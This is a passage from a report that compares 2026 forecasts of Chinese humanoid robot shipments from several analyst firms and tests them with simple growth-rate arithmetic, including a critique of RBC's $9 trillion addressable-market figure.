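| TrendForce, April 2026 | Chinese output in 2026 | Up to 94% |
| Counterpoint, August 2026 | More than 50,000 shipped in 2026 | 210% |
| TechNode, August 2026 | 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 | 70% a year after 2026 |
| IDC, April 2026 | More than 510,000 in 2030 | Nearly 95% a year |
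| Omdia, January 2026 | Nearly 2.6 million in 2035 | 70% a year from 2025 |

TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) forecasts growth that already looks too low. A 94% increase from the 13,000 robots that Omdia counted in 2025 would bring output to about 25,000, but Counterpoint counted 22,000 in the first six months of 2026. TrendForce may have started from a higher figure for 2025.

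The longer forecasts depend mostly on how long rapid growth lasts. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) and Omdia's forecast, which Gizmochina (2026) reports, are compatible if growth slows to about 39% a year after 2030. If growth stayed at IDC's rate until 2035, annual shipments would reach 14 million, more than five times Omdia's figure.

The bank RBC gives the highest estimate, a "total addressable market" of $9 trillion by 2050, according to Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. This is what customers would spend if everyone who could use the product bought it, so it isn't a forecast of sales. If each robot brought in $10,000 a year, $9 trillion a year would require 900 million robots.

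Omdia expects robots to become more capable and cheaper, and Counterpoint expects service and industrial jobs to overtake shows and research within five years. The forecasts for 2030 depend on something like this. If demand from shows, research and service jobs did not change, factories and warehouses would have to buy almost 60 times as many humanoids as they do now for shipments to reach 500,000 a year.
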